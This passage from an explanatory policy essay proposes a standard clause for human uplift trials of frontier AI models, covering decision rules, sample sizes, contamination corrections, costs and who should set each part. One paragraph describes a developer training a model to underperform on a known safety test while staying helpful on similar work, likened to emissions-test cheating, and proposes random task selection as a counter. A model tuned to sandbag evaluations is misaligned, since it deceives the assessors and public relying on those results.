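| Decision rule | The developer applies stronger safeguards unless the 95 per cent interval for the new model's gain over the control group lies entirely below 10 points. | An inconclusive trial leads to caution. |
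| Validity check | A trial can clear the new model only if the stored model significantly outperforms the control group. | A task on which no help shows can't establish that a model is safe. |
| Registration | The developer registers all of these details before recruiting. | Nobody can change the comparison after seeing the results. |

The stored open-weight model should be one that clearly raised scores on a similar task in an earlier trial.

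If scores have a standard deviation of 20, the decision rule clears a model with roughly the following probabilities, before the validity check.

| True gain from the new model (points) | Chance of clearing it with 25 people per group (%) | Chance of clearing it with 175 people per group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 23 | 91 |
| 5 | 14 | 65 |
| 8 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A developer whose model provides almost no uplift has good reason to pay for the larger trial, but one whose model adds 10 points gains nothing by changing the sample size. The validity check rarely fails by chance in the larger trial, because 175 people per group would be enough to detect the effect about 96 per cent of the time if the stored model truly adds 8 points.

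Contamination could still help a dangerous model pass, so the clause also needs a correction. Suppose the measured gain is 5.5 points, the upper end of its interval is 9.7, and 8 per cent of the control group used AI or didn't answer the survey. The developer cautiously assumes that all of them got the AI's full benefit and divides the upper end by 0.92. This raises it to 10.5 points, so the model no longer passes.

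The rule's main weakness is that it uses an average. A model that enabled two people in 100 to write a workable plan, and did nothing for the other 98, would barely move the average score. The developer should therefore also publish the number of workable plans in each group, and an outside assessor should be able to require stronger safeguards based on those numbers.

### Objections to the clause

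One clause can't cover every threat. Gupta and colleagues needed different eligibility limits for each kind of weapon. An interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that a study of one route to misuse can't rule out uplift on the others. Testing a threshold for novel weapons would require specialist participants and a different task. But several developers describe similar people in their thresholds for known weapons, so they could share this clause. A developer worried about an unusual attacker could run an extra trial, as long as it also ran the standard one.

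The list of control tools will go out of date as websites close and search engines improve. A standards body could revise it every two years. In one trial after each revision, half of the control group could get the old list and half the new one. If people with the new list scored 4 points higher, readers could allow for that when comparing new trials with old ones. But with about 88 people on each list, the estimate would be uncertain by about plus or minus 6 points, so researchers would have to pool results from several trials to measure a small change.

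The cost is considerable, but a large developer could afford it. At the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, 525 people working for 16 hours would earn about $235,000, plus up to $118,000 in bonuses. If four specialists each spent an hour on every plan at $100 an hour, grading would add $210,000. The total of about $560,000 excludes staff and recruitment but is less than a third of what the Active Site trial cost.

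Developers could save money by sharing control groups. Three separate trials under the clause would need 1,575 people. A joint trial of three new models would need five groups, or 875 people, and would also compare the models directly. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a similar arrangement for tasks, with several organisations contributing to a shared library.

Delay is harder to deal with. Paskov and colleagues note that rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years, during which the model and even the research question may change. A developer could run the standard trial once a year on its strongest model. If a later model scored much higher on automated tests, the developer would treat it as having crossed the threshold until the next trial. Some harmless models would then be restricted unnecessarily for months, which would hinder legitimate users. The developer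 could shorten that period by testing sooner.

The task and its scoring guide could be hazardous to publish, but the dates, wages and sample sizes in the clause would not help an attacker. STREAM recommends that the developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its public report. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that advisory boards of relevant experts review the hazards. Different readers could then receive different levels of detail.

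Keeping the task secret would also reduce a problem the standard creates. Developers who know exactly how a test works can tune a product to pass it, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. An AI developer could train its model to perform poorly on one known task while leaving it just as helpful with similar work. To make this harder, an assessor could prepare several equivalent tasks and pick one at random after the developer has submitted the model.

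### Who should choose

A standards body could prescribe the control group, set a default that developers can change if they justify the change, or let an outside assessor choose the group.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Results are comparable, and no developer can pick a favourable control | A mistake in the standard affects every trial |
| Default with justified departures | Developers can adapt the trial to new threats and tools | Departures can become routine |
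| Outside assessor | The company that wants to release the model doesn't make the choice | The result depends on the assessor's skill and independence |

A standard is best suited to prescribing details where consistency matters more than the exact value, such as the date of the tool list or the treatment of people who don't answer the survey. Prescribing the task is riskier. Active Site's pilot greatly overestimated how many people would complete two of the three core tasks. If a standards body made the same error, every developer would run a trial with tasks too hard for it to detect uplift. The field also has little experience to draw on. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research transparency rules that a committee proposed in 2015 and substantially revised in 2025, after thousands of journals had used them.

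A standard that sets a default control group but allows justified departures would be closest to E10. That approach works for drugs partly because a regulator reads the justification and can refuse approval. A developer that only has to convince itself could justify almost anything, so it should register any departure before it recruits participants and keep the standard control group alongside its preferred one. Keeping both groups would require 175 more people under the specimen clause, but readers could then see how much the developer's choice changed the result.

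An outside assessor takes the decision away from the company, but someone still has to pay the assessor and provide the model. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the EU code already has an appendix on independent external evaluators. But independence can be fragile. Paskov and colleagues report that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but their ability to negotiate such a contract may depend on how much they rely on the developer. An assessor who wants more work from the same company has a reason to choose a comparison that makes the model look safer. If assessors expect blame only for missed dangers, they have a reason to choose a weak control group, which makes any model look more dangerous.

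Different parties should set different parts of the clause. A standards body should prescribe the tool list, the way to count contamination and the decision rule, because flexibility there benefits developers most and the public least. Eligibility, pay and training could be defaults, since different threats call for different participants. An assessor whom the developer can't dismiss should choose the task and rule on departures before anyone sees the results. The dated tool list would be easiest to adopt first because it needs no new institution. Developers could agree on one through the Frontier Model Forum and use it in their next trials.
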